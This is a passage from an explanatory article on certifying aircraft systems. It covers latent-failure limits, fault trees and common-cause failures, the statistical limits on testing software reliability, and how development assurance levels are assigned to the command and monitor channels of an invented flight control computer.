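In the invented design, once the monitor has failed, only the command channel's failure rate of 10^-5 per hour remains. This equals the second limit, so the design meets it with no margin. The limit of 1/1000 requires 10^-6 × T to be no more than 10^-3, so the test interval T can't exceed 1,000 hours. Testing every 1,000 hours meets both limits but fails the overall target of 10^-9. The FAA notes that when the remaining failure rate is 10^-5 per hour, the probability of the latent failure must be 10^-4 or less to meet the overall target. This monitor would therefore need a test every 100 hours.

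A design can also meet the overall target but fail the separate limits. The FAA's guidance gives an example of a fault tree with seven cut sets for a 2.5-hour flight. The sum of their probabilities, divided by the flight length, is about 9 × 10^-10 per hour, which is within the target, but three of the cut sets don't comply with the limits. In one, a latent failure is checked for only every 1,000 hours, and its probability reaches 4/1000. The other two share a latent failure, and the active failures that could follow it are too frequent.

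The requirement to consider more fault tolerance might be the hardest for this manufacturer to meet, because the computer could test its own monitor at power-up before every flight. If flights last five hours and the test catches every monitor failure, the average rate falls to 2.5 × 10^-11 per hour. The two-failure requirements would also no longer apply, because the failure couldn't stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer would have to explain why such a test is impractical before it could rely on mechanics to check the monitor, and the FAA considers periodic checks undesirable where reliable automatic monitoring is available. The FAA's example of a design change that removed a two-failure condition is the third lock it ordered on the thrust reverser after the loss of Lauda Air Flight 004 in 1991. With that lock, three failures would have to coincide instead of two.

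A broader requirement covers any latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The applicant must eliminate the failure if practical and otherwise minimise the time it can last, unless the system would meet its targets even with the failure present. The FAA first proposed applying the 1/1000 limit to all such failures. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would apply even where four or five failures had to coincide, and the agency moved it into guidance as one way to comply. According to the guidance, frequent checks may introduce new errors if they require mechanics to do complex work at the gate, and it can be safer to wait until the aircraft is in a proper maintenance facility.

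If the manufacturer relies on a test scheduled at interval T, the test becomes a candidate "certification maintenance requirement". If a committee of experts confirms it, the manufacturer must list it among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. The FAA illustrates why such tasks matter with the 2000 crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which killed all 88 people on board. A jackscrew assembly that controlled the aircraft's pitch failed after insufficient lubrication let a critical part wear too fast.

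### Checking the finished design

In the final assessment, engineers replace the budgets with failure rates for the actual equipment. Many of these rates come from a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst starts with a component, lists the ways it can fail, and works out how each failure would affect the system and the aircraft.

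The FAA accepts that nobody can do this for every part of a modern microcircuit. Analysts may instead examine blocks of circuitry by function and compensate for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions. For example, many faults in the command channel's processor would stop it, but if the analyst can't tell how many, the safe choice is to assume that every fault produces a wrong command.

Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against building a fault tree by joining FMEAs. An FMEA starts from causes the analyst selected, and nothing in its structure ensures that the list is complete, so it is more useful as a check on a separate tree. The FAA likewise notes that an FMEA typically covers only the dominant ways in which components fail. It could omit an intermittent short circuit in the signal that a monitor watches, which might let a wrong command past the monitor. An analyst working down a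 tree has to ask why the monitor might miss a wrong command, and is more likely to find the short circuit.

The rates vary in quality. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank operating data on the same component first among sources and standard reliability handbooks last. For events outside the equipment, the FAA publishes probabilities that applicants may use without further justification, but some of these are also uncertain. For the probability that a flight will need its stall warning, the FAA gives both 10^-2, from observation in service, and 4 × 10^-6, from a Dutch research report it sponsored. Multiplying the probability of a failed stall warning by one value instead of the other would change the result by a factor of 2,500.

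Errors of this size are unusual for electronic components, and engineers can often correct an inaccurate failure rate later with service data. A mistaken assumption of independence is harder to correct, because the error is in the decision to multiply the failure probabilities.

### The search for common causes

A fault tree handles a shared part correctly if the analyst notices that it is shared. Suppose the two channels had a common power supply, and a fault in it, P, could corrupt the command and disable the monitor. With C for other command failures and M for other monitor failures, the top event would be

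(P or C) and (P or M) = P or (C and M).

P alone is now a minimal cut set. If the analyst had entered "command power fault" and "monitor power fault" as separate events, the fault-tree software would have multiplied their probabilities and produced a very small result.

Some shared causes never appear in the tree as a named part. Suppose 1% of the command channel's failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both channels overheat when a cooling fan stops. These failures produce undetected wrong commands at a rate of

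0.01 × 10^-5 = 10^-7 per hour.

This is a hundred times the limit, and two hundred times the 5 × 10^-10 that the analyst calculated for a test every 100 hours. Testing more often now barely lowers the total, which is 1.05 × 10^-7 with a 1,000-hour interval and 1.00 × 10^-7 with a 100-hour interval, because the monitor can pass its test and then fail together with the command channel a few hours later.

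*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, includes this kind of calculation, the "beta-factor model", among several ways to represent dependence. Beta is the share of failures with a common cause, here 0.01. To keep the common-cause contribution within 10^-9, beta would have to be no more than 10^-4, or one command failure in 10,000. At 10^-5 failures per hour, the fleet would need a billion flight hours to produce 10,000 command failures. Engineers therefore can't confirm such a small beta from service data any more easily than the original 10^-9 target, and they have to support the assumption of independence in some other way.

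Even a small beta would not make the design acceptable, because the FAA would count the linked failures as a single failure. If the manufacturer knows that a stopped fan disables both channels, it has to change the design.

Engineers look for such causes in three kinds of analysis, all mostly qualitative:

- In a zonal safety analysis, they go through the aircraft one area at a time. Two channels that are separate on the wiring diagram may sit on the same shelf, and a mechanic who removes one may damage the other's cable.
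- In a particular risk analysis, they take one outside event, such as a tyre burst, a bird strike, a fire or leaking fluid, and trace everything it could damage. If fragments from a tyre could cut both channels' wiring, the channels are not independent in that event.
- In a common mode analysis, they go back to the AND gates in the fault tree and ask whether the failures under each one could share a cause, including errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance.

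Separate wiring would not protect the channels from an error in their common specification. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example of a shared installation error, in which check valves were installed backwards and nobody noticed because nobody tested them afterwards. In the flight control computer, a technician could make the same wrong adjustment to both channels, or one sensor could send a false airspeed to both. The monitor would then not detect the wrong command.

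These analyses depend on people thinking of the right causes. If engineers find a shared cause, they can remove it or add it to the tree, but if they find none, they treat the channels as independent and multiply their failure probabilities. Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that an analysis that neglects common causes can significantly underestimate the probability of the top event. In the invented example, the tree underestimates it by a factor of 200, even though every failure rate in the tree is correct.

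### Software in the tree

An analyst can put a software error in a fault tree like any other cause. In the tree for the undetected wrong command, "error in the command program" would go under the OR gate beside the processor, the input circuit and the output circuit. "Error in the monitor program" would go beside the relay and the comparison circuit.

The tree's structure is informative even without numbers. If both channels run the same code, the same error appears on both sides of the AND gate, as the shared power supply did, and is a minimal cut set on its own. Writing a separate program for each channel removes that cut set, but the AND gate then depends on the assumption that separately written programs don't contain related errors.

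The calculation needs a probability for every event at the bottom of the tree. The FAA's instructions call for constant hardware failure rates, measured after early defects have disappeared and before parts wear out. The analyst can find such a rate for the relay but not for either program, because software failures are systematic.

Leaving the two software events out of the calculation is the same as setting both to zero. The rate of 5 × 10^-10 per hour for a test every 100 hours therefore covers only random hardware failures, and it would be the same however many errors the programs contained.

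## Why software is not given a failure rate

Leaving software out of a fault tree can lead engineers to improve the wrong component. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example in which the top event occurs if C fails, or if A and B both fail. A is a program, while B and C are physical parts with failure rates of 10^-2 and 10^-5. If the analyst gives the program an implausibly low rate, such as 10^-31, C appears to cause nearly all the failures, and engineers will start by improving C. But if 10^-2 is the best rate the analyst can justify for the program, A and B together contribute 10^-4, ten times as much as C. Ashmore argues that an estimate within a factor of ten would be good enough for decisions like this.

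Nobody can test software for long enough to confirm a failure rate as low as 10^-9 per hour. This is a much stronger objection to giving software a failure rate than some engineers' claim that it can't have one because it is deterministic.

### Deterministic code and uncertain inputs

Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0. In their view, a correct program never fails and an incorrect one fails whenever its triggering conditions recur, so there is nothing random to measure.

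Littlewood had already answered this argument in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000). He points out that calling a failure "systematic" means only that the same input produces it every time. When that input will arrive is still uncertain. In the flight control computer, the misplaced plus sign matters only at one unusual combination of speed and flap setting, and nobody knows which flight will reach it next. If aircraft reach that combination at random about once in ten million flight hours, the command channel fails at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, although nothing in the program is random.

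In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, described this with a simple model. If a program fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs per hour, the probability that it fails within t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt).

This is the formula for hardware with a constant failure rate of Kp. A flight control program that runs ten times a second receives 36,000 inputs an hour. To keep its failure rate to 10^-9 per hour, it can fail on at most one input in 36 trillion.

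A program's failure rate depends on how the program is used. An airline with short routes changes flap settings more often, so its aircraft might reach the dangerous combination more often than another airline's, even with identical code. This makes the rate harder to estimate, but the idea of a rate still makes sense.

### How long a test would take

If software fails at a rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough for this probability to fall to 5%. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ. For a rate of 10^-9 per hour, t is about 3 × 10^9 hours, which is about 342,000 years of continuous testing on one rig, or 342 years on a thousand rigs.

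*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a multiplier of 4.6 instead of 3 for 99% confidence, which makes the test 525,000 years long. Even in airline service, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years to accumulate three billion hours.

Butler and Finelli used a requirement ten times stricter, allowing a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, or 10^-10 per hour. Software that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years to appear, and they thought the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

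They also considered testing faster than real time. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control program receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time. Systems that receive inputs less often usually do more computing for each one, and testers also have to check every answer, which can take longer than producing it.

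Statistical testing works for less strict targets. Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, puts the practical limit at a failure probability of about 10^-4 per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. This suits equipment such as emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors. Showing 10^-4 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of this size for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England.

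For a small enough program, testers can avoid statistics by trying every possible input. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. He calculates that a 32-core machine could cover all of the about 134 million combinations of three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags within a day. Six 16-bit numbers have 8 × 10^28 combinations, which would take 2.5 × 10^15 years to test at a million tests per second.

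Ashmore suggests that exhaustive testing may still suit part of a monitor. If the flight control computer's monitor compares two 12-bit elevator positions, there are only 17 million pairs, so testers could try every pair and check that the monitor disconnects the command channel whenever it should. They would still have to test the much larger program that calculates the monitor's own value for the elevator position.

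A long test also predicts less than people might expect. Suppose the testers have no reason beforehand to prefer one failure rate to another. After t0 hours without a failure, they can weight each possible rate λ by e^(−λt0), the probability that software with that rate would have survived the test. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over these weights gives

t0 / (t0 + t).

If t equals t0, the result is one half. This means that after any failure-free period, the software has only an even chance of surviving another period of the same length, a result Littlewood and Strigini published in 1993. If the manufacturer of the invented airliner completes 3,000 hours of flight tests without a software failure, the probability that the fleet completes its 3 × 10^8 hours without one is about 1 in 100,000.

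### Extrapolating from corrected errors

Testers usually see failures. They find the error, correct it and continue, and the intervals between failures tend to lengthen. Analysts can fit a curve to these intervals, called a reliability growth model, and use the trend to estimate the latest version's reliability. In principle this saves time, because evidence from earlier versions counts too. According to Littlewood, such models can give accurate predictions when the reliability target is modest, and analysts can check how well a model has predicted a given program's failures so far.

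Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which testers removed errors one at a time from six programs. In one program the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six errors. The points lie roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Butler and Finelli extended the line down to the required 2.8 × 10^-15. It reaches this level after testers remove 23 errors. But they can't correct the 23rd error until it causes a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on average at ten inputs per second. For the other five programs, the wait for the last error ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

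This assumes that the straight line continues across eleven orders of magnitude for which nobody has data. Even if it does, the model saves little time.

Littlewood explains that testing brings diminishing returns because errors that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. Those that remain take longer to find, and correcting them makes less difference. One command and control system had run for 6,380 seconds by its 40th failure, when a growth model put the mean time to the next failure at 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, the total running time was nearly twelve times as long, but the estimate was less than four times as high. In data that Adams published in 1984 on large IBM systems, about a third of the errors would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

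A more serious problem for safety-critical software, according to Littlewood, is that a correction can introduce a new error, and there is no limit to how much worse that error may be. Failures recorded before the last correction give no information about the new error. A cautious assessor would therefore treat the corrected program as new and count only the hours since the correction, so the 342,000 years of testing would be needed again.

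### The wording of DO-178B and DO-178C

RTCA considered numerical requirements for software when it prepared DO-178B, the 1992 edition of its software standard. In a passage that Littlewood quotes, RTCA says it examined ways to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification, but concluded that the results could not yet be trusted enough for certification.

The position is unchanged in DO-178C, the 2011 edition. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that developing software to a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Safety analysts therefore can't treat level A as a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour and enter that number in a fault tree. RTCA also declined to give guidance on models that predict reliability from features of the development, such as code structure or how quickly testers find defects, because it still had no confidence in their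 results.

RTCA objects in these passages that nobody can estimate the probability well enough, and neither edition appeals to determinism. RTCA also leaves room for better methods. The contents of DO-178C, which the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) reproduces, list software reliability models and product service history under "Alternative Methods". Rushby says in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that justifying an alternative is difficult because DO-178C doesn't explain why its own methods satisfy the assurance objectives.

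Littlewood had a similar complaint about DO-178B. He wrote that if the standard sets no numbers but authorities accept it for equipment that must meet 10^-9, readers can only assume that its procedures are somehow sufficient. He agreed that good practice was necessary for very reliable software, but saw no evidence that it was enough.

### Conditions for valid statistics

Outside aviation, the general safety standard IEC 61508 includes an annex with a table of the failure-free hours that would support each of its safety levels. Ladkin and Littlewood had heard from assessors that many developers just put their operating hours into this table and read off a result. They say this generally won't work, because the calculation is valid only under strict conditions:

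- The future inputs must have the same distribution as the past inputs.
- The probability of failure must stay constant, and each result must be independent of earlier ones.
- Somebody must have detected and recorded every failure.
- No unnoticed feature of the environment may affect the software.

Software that has worked perfectly in the past can fail when its conditions of use change slightly. Some programs have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs activates, and in this mode they stop performing their normal function. If that combination never occurred in past use but occasionally occurs in a new installation, the program will fail there. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

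Daniels and Tudor think the second condition rarely holds, because most programs store information from one run to the next. They imagine a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times in a row, then produces a wrong output when the counter returns to zero. They also imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

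The leap-year example also shows a problem with using many rigs to shorten a test. A thousand copies started on the same day would accumulate 35 million failure-free hours, and then all would fail together. The hours are not independent evidence, because every copy runs on the same dates.

Ladkin and Littlewood accept that almost no safety software is literally free of stored information. They reply that if a system returns to a known state at regular points, analysts can treat everything it receives between two such points as a single input. One input to the flight control computer could be everything the sensors and pilots send between power-up and shutdown. This would solve the problem of the counter if it resets at power-up, but it doesn't shorten the test. With five-hour flights, the target becomes 5 × 10^-9 per flight, and testers would need 600 million flights without a failure, which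 is the same three billion hours.

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies this to a company that wants to use an operating system where the failure rate must be below 10^-7 per hour. The company has records of 10^8 failure-free hours, which is more than the table requires. But each run, from start-up to shutdown, almost certainly received a sequence of inputs that had never occurred before. Ladkin concludes that for the records to count as evidence, future runs would have to repeat exactly these sequences, which is implausible.

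This seems too strict. The statistics require future runs to draw on the same population of input sequences as past runs, but not to repeat the same sequences, just as pollsters need election-day voters to come from the population they sampled but not to be the same people. The company would still have to show that its new use meets this requirement, and it's hard to see how it could do that for a general-purpose operating system.

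Ashmore adds that, in practice, the test hardware must behave like the real hardware, and testers need an automatic way to judge millions of results. He also concedes that software running continuously in real time is a difficult case, since even a target of 10^-6 per hour requires 4.6 million hours of testing.

### Service history as evidence

Software that has already flown for years comes with operating hours that nobody had to pay for. In a study for the FAA, Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*, proposed a way to exchange those hours for credit towards a development assurance level. The authors, who worked at the avionics company Thales, set the minimum period at

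C / P hours,

where P is the probability limit for the failure condition and C is the component's contribution to that condition. If C is 1, the current limits give a minimum of a thousand hours for level D, 100,000 for level C, ten million for level B and a billion for level A. The applicant must also describe the system in more detail at the higher levels, and must show that the component has had no more than one failure in the period.

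The probability limits come from the analysis of random hardware failures. To apply them to software, Mutuel and colleagues assume that design errors cause failures as often as random faults do, citing a lack of relevant statistics. Their criterion is also more lenient than a 95% confidence test. Software with a true rate of 3 × 10^-9 per hour, three times the limit for a catastrophic condition, would have about a 20% chance of passing by failing no more than once in a billion hours.

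Even the lenient criterion cannot be met for the most critical software. The hypothetical fleet of 5,000 aircraft would fly 3 × 10^8 hours in its lifetime, less than a third of the hours level A would require. The criterion is much more realistic for level C, because a fleet of a hundred aircraft could fly the required 100,000 hours in four months.

After any change to the software, the earlier hours may no longer count. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count unless the developer can justify keeping it. They also point out that 10,000 hours without a failure is much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten corrections, although neither program has any known defects at the end.

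The study found that certification projects in 2016 considered service history only for level D electronic hardware and not for software, so Mutuel and colleagues had no real software data to test their proposal. They blamed this on the industry's lack of agreement on when a reliability model fits well enough. Their report does not represent FAA policy. Daniels and Tudor report that RTCA later asked a committee to develop guidance on service history and on commercial and open-source software.

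### The probability that software is fault-free

The calculations so far ignore how developers built the software. A program that somebody wrote over a weekend and one that a team spent five years reviewing would need the same 342,000 years of testing. Rushby's 2015 report includes an argument that gives credit for the development work. He supposes that this work justifies some probability p that the software is fault-free, meaning that it contains no error that could make it violate its requirements. If the software is fault-free, it survives any number of flights. If it isn't, it fails on each flight with some probability q. The probability that it survives n flights is therefore

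p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n.

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first term stays the same. However many flights the fleet makes, the probability that the software never fails is at least p.

This replaces an extremely small number with an ordinary one. A failure condition that occurs at exactly 10^-9 per hour has a 26% chance of occurring at least once in the life of the invented fleet. Software with a 74% chance of being fault-free has at most the same 26% chance of failing at least once in that time. Engineers can sensibly discuss whether they are 74% or 99% sure that a program is fault-free.

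The two claims are still not equivalent, because p sets no limit on how often faulty software fails. If the software has an error, it might fail once in every thousand flights, and the fleet would have many accidents before anyone grounded it. Rushby accepts that certifiers and the public will want some protection in this case too, and that protection depends on q.

Nobody knows q, and any assumed distribution for it would be hard to defend. Rushby therefore uses a result by Strigini and Povyakalo, who found the distribution that gives the most pessimistic prediction. This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference: the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and assumes the worst about the rest. If the software has already completed r flights without a failure, the probability that it also completes the rest of n flights is

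[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r],

and the assessor chooses the value of q that makes this as small as possible. A large q is not the worst case, because the software would probably have failed already. A tiny q isn't either, because the software would probably survive the remaining flights. The most dangerous error is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far and common enough to appear later.

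The formula gives these worst-case probabilities of at least one failure in the remaining flights:

| Failure-free flights so far, as a share of all n | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.5% | 0.95% |
| 1 in 10 | 7.1% | 0.70% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.6% | 0.25% |

According to Rushby, experience starts to make a clear difference once the fleet has completed about a tenth of the flights in question. An aircraft type may make 10^8 or 10^9 flights in its life, while flight tests before certification might provide only a thousand. He suggests that the authority doesn't need to consider the type's whole life at the start. A thousand test flights are a tenth of 10,000, and ten aircraft that each make five flights a day would complete the other 9,000 in six months. If nothing fails, those flights become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet, and the process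 repeats. Rushby calls this "bootstrapping" and contends that it is the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in industries such as commercial aviation.

The argument explains how authorities can reasonably approve software that nobody has tested for a billion hours. It also implies that the safety of passengers in the first six months depends mostly on p. If p is 0.9, the worst-case probability of a failure in that period is about 7%, which nobody would accept for a failure that could destroy an aircraft. The argument therefore works only if p is high from the start. It also depends on airlines reporting software failures reliably, and it becomes somewhat weaker whenever the manufacturer installs a new version.

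### Where the probability comes from

Rushby treats p as a subjective probability, meaning how confident an assessor is in the argument that the code is correct. An assessor can estimate it by dividing the argument into separate claims and combining the confidence in each. If ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all ten are true is about 0.9. For a hundred claims, it is about 0.37. DO-178C has 71 objectives for the most critical software, and 0.99 to the power of 71 is about 0.49.

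That isn't a serious estimate of p, because the objectives overlap and a team that falls short on one may still have written a correct program. Rushby himself considers such calculations too crude and too pessimistic. He also describes networks of conditional probabilities, which can represent how one piece of evidence depends on another. But assessors struggle to supply the probabilities, so he values these networks mainly for exploring how much each kind of evidence contributes.

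An assessor could also look at the record of earlier programs. If 300 programs had gone through the same process and all were fault-free, the assessor could be 95% confident that p was at least 0.99. But nobody can observe that a program is fault-free, only that it hasn't failed yet. An error like the rarest ones in the IBM data would probably never appear on a single computer. Large fleets help because 5,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year accumulate 5,000 years of operation in about three years. A long record in a large fleet is therefore meaningful evidence about a program, provided nobody has changed the code.

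Littlewood doubts that such a record would show how reliable a new program is. In 2000, he found surprisingly little data on how programs from a given process perform in service. Even with plenty of data, an assessor would learn only the average reliability of such programs, and the next one might be worse.

He also wrote that a claim of perfection would not be believable for a system as complex as the main protection system at Sizewell B, which had about 100,000 lines of code. Rushby, by contrast, uses 0.99 as an example of the probability of perfection that software assurance might justify. They may disagree less than this suggests, because Rushby also applies his formula to a single safety property. It is easier to believe that no error in the flight control computer can produce an undetected wrong elevator command than that its software has no errors at all.

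In practice, p depends on expert judgment. At Sizewell B, the original target was a failure probability of 10^-4 per demand. Experts reviewed the development process, the tests and an extensive analysis of the code, and agreed that the evidence supported only 10^-3. Littlewood saw the good safety record of recent airliners as a sign that competent engineers can make such judgments well, and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket as a sign that equally competent engineers can get them wrong. Rushby wrote in 2015 that formal ways of weighing the evidence had not yet been demonstrated in practice.

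Even a well-founded p would not account for errors in the system requirements, because Rushby counts software as correct if it meets them. If the requirements specify the wrong elevator position for some combination of speed and flap setting, a fault-free program will command the wrong position whenever that combination occurs.

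## How severity sets the development assurance level of a software item

The manufacturer of the flight control computer has no failure rate for either channel's program, but it still has to convince the authority that errors in the programs won't endanger the aircraft. It does this through development assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting such errors. Developers could check a program indefinitely, so someone has to decide how much checking is enough. According to the FAA, the rigour of this work should depend on how severely the airplane could be affected if the system malfunctioned or stopped.

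The severity of a failure condition therefore sets both a probability limit for random failures and a development assurance level, graded from A to E, for development errors. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), which answers comments on a proposed change to the guidance for airliners, translates an objective such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A, when the concern is development errors.

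| Most severe failure condition of the function | Level |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A |
| Hazardous | B |
| Major | C |
| Minor | D |
| No safety effect | E |

Each letter stands for an amount of work. In 2019 EASA and the FAA set up the SW&AEH Task Force to identify what their software and hardware standards achieve, so that engineers could judge standards from other industries against them. The task force's *Abstraction Layer* (2023) contains twenty criteria for a development process and shows which details apply at which level. For example, the task force generally expects independent checks at levels A and B. DO-178C lists the software objectives for each level.

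Many functions contribute to several failure conditions, and the most severe one sets the level. If engineers underrate that severity, as Boeing did for a flight control function on the 737 MAX, the level may be too low even if the developers do their work well.

### Why level A does not mean 10^-9

A catastrophic failure condition leads both to a limit of 10^-9 per flight hour and to level A. The FAA's guidance for small airplanes has a table that includes assurance levels. EASA proposed adding a row of levels to its table for airliners, which would have put 10^-9 and level A in the same column for catastrophic conditions.

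EASA attached a note saying that there was "no direct correlation" between the levels and the probabilities. Boeing replied that this was true but looked contradictory, because the table showed both following directly from severity. Another commenter, signing as "UoY" (probably the University of York), strongly supported the note. The commenter had seen many organisations read the guidance as setting only a probability target. When they discovered that they also had to do development assurance, they tried to convert levels into probabilities so that this work would count towards the target. The commenter called this "theoretically and practically incorrect" and reported several real cases.

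Converting levels to failure probabilities gives results that conflict with the standard for assigning levels. If each letter stood for the probability limit of its severity class during a one-hour flight, two independent level B programs would both fail with probability 10^-7 × 10^-7 = 10^-14. That is 100,000 times lower than the limit for a catastrophic condition, yet the standard lists two Bs as one of the minimum combinations for such a condition. Three independent level D programs would meet the 10^-9 limit exactly, but the standard does not accept that combination.

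The severity of a failure condition sets both a limit on random hardware failures and a development assurance level for the software. When a failure would be catastrophic, the manufacturer has to show that random hardware failures stay within 10^-9 per flight hour and, separately, that it developed the software to the required level. Similarly, a bank that stores more money may buy a thicker vault door and check its guards' backgrounds more thoroughly, but nobody would use the background checks to calculate the strength of the door.

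The probability of an outside event, such as a cargo fire or windshear, can affect the level assigned to a function that protects the aircraft against it. Losing the protection matters more if the event is common, so engineers may consider the event's frequency when they assign the level. If losing the protection during the event would be hazardous or catastrophic, the function still needs at least level C. The calculation does not include a failure rate for the software.

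### A level for the function and a level for each item

The rules for assigning levels are in ARP4754, SAE International's standard for developing aircraft and systems. The details below come from revision A, published in 2010, the edition the FAA recognises in its circular on the subject.

Engineers assign levels in two stages. They first give each function, such as controlling pitch, a "function development assurance level", which determines how rigorously they develop the function's requirements and check them for completeness and correctness. They then give each piece of software or electronic hardware that carries out the function an "item development assurance level". For software, DO-178C uses the term "software level".

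Both stages are necessary because a program that meets its requirements may still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. The function level determines how carefully engineers examine the requirements, and the item level determines how carefully they turn those requirements into code.

In the simplest assignment, everything developed for a function receives the function's level. Pitch control can contribute to a catastrophic condition, so its requirements, both programs and any complex electronics would be level A. If a single level A development is the only protection against a catastrophic error, the authority may ask for further evidence that independent checks would have found such an error.

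Simple parts don't need this process if engineers can test and analyse them completely. Engineers may then treat them as equivalent to level A. The monitor's disconnect relay would probably qualify. GE Aviation told EASA it was concerned about attempts to apply development assurance to simple mechanical systems, where traditional methods already worked well, and the agency agreed that full testing and analysis could be enough.

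### When two errors have to coincide

In the flight control computer, an error in the command channel is catastrophic only if the monitor fails to detect the wrong command. Because of this architecture, engineers can assign a level lower than A to one or both channels.

They begin with "functional failure sets". A functional failure set is like a minimal cut set in a fault tree, but deals with development errors instead of failures. Its members are functions or items, and errors in all of them together could cause the failure condition. If an error in one member is enough, the set has only that member. If the channels are independent, the set for the undetected wrong elevator command has two members, the command channel and the monitor channel.

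For a catastrophic condition, a set with several independent members must have either one member at level A or two at level B. Every other member must be at least level C, and higher if an error in that member alone could cause a hazardous condition. The pattern is similar for less severe conditions:

| Failure condition | Set with one member | Set with several independent members | Lowest level for the others |
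|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, or two at B | C |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, or two at C | D |
| Major | C | One at C, or two at D | Set by their own effects |
| Minor | D | One at D | Set by their own effects |

Even with this credit, the work of showing that the members are independent stays at the level of the failure condition, which is level A for a catastrophic one. Engineers must also examine at level A how the members interact. Two level B channels therefore still need some level A work on the computer as a whole.

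Engineers also have to stay in the same row of the table, however many times they divide a function. Otherwise they could replace an A with two Bs, then each B with two Cs, and end up protecting the aircraft with four level C programs. Beland (2008), in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, jokingly called this "DALgebra", after DAL, the usual abbreviation for the levels. Beland, a Boeing engineer, was presenting a draft of revision A to an FAA conference on behalf of the committees that wrote it. Under the committees' rule, every set for a catastrophic condition keeps at least one A or two Bs.

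### What counts as independent

Revision A distinguishes two kinds of independence, which protect against different errors.

Functions are independent if they have different requirements, so that the same mistake is unlikely to be in both. For example, an aircraft can slow down on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers. It can also estimate its fuel from probes in the tanks or from the rate at which the engines have burned it. A wrong requirement for the probes would probably not affect the calculation from fuel flow.

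Two items are independent if developers built them differently enough that the same design or coding error is unlikely to be in both. The manufacturer might use separate teams, programming languages, operating systems or processors. These differences don't help if both teams start from the same wrong requirement.

The applicant has to prove independence, so it can't claim that two items are independent if it can't tell whether they share a source of error. Experts from the Brazilian, Canadian, European and US authorities, who met between 2022 and 2025, give more detailed advice in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. In their view, what two functions do must be sufficiently different, although they concede that it is difficult to say how different. It is not enough for one team to write a requirement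 as text and another to draw it as a diagram. The experts recommend making the second function simpler or having it use fewer sensors.

They also explain that each difference protects only against certain errors. If the manufacturer compiles one program with two different compilers, an error in one compiler shouldn't affect both channels, but a mistake in the source code or the requirements still would.

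### Levels for the command and monitor channels

The flight control computer's monitor calculates the same elevator position as the command channel. If both follow one specification for that calculation, they are not functionally independent. The manufacturer could make them independent by giving the monitor a different, simpler function. For example, the monitor could use airspeed and measured pitch rate to calculate a safe range of elevator positions, and disconnect the command channel if the elevator leaves that range.

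If the manufacturer does this and also has separate teams write the two programs, it can develop the command channel's requirements and program at level A and the monitor's at level C, or develop everything in both channels at level B.

It can't mix these freely. Suppose it develops both sets of requirements at level B, then writes the command program at level A and the monitor program at level C. The two programs satisfy the rule on their own. But an error in the command channel's requirements could coincide with an error in the monitor's program, and that pair is at levels B and C, which doesn't satisfy the rule. Engineers therefore have to check every combination of a requirements error in one channel and a coding error in the other.

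Sharing requirements or code removes some or all of the credit:

| What the channels share | Requirements | Command program | Monitor program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that could introduce a common error | A for command, C for monitor | A | C |
| Nothing that could introduce a common error | B for both | B | B |
| The operating system | B for both | B | B |
| The requirements, but not the programs | A | A, or B | C, or B |
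| The requirements and the code | A | A | A |

If both channels use the same operating system, an error in it could both make the command channel send a wrong position and stop the monitor from reacting. The operating system would then be a functional failure set on its own and need level A, even though the programs running on it could stay at level B.

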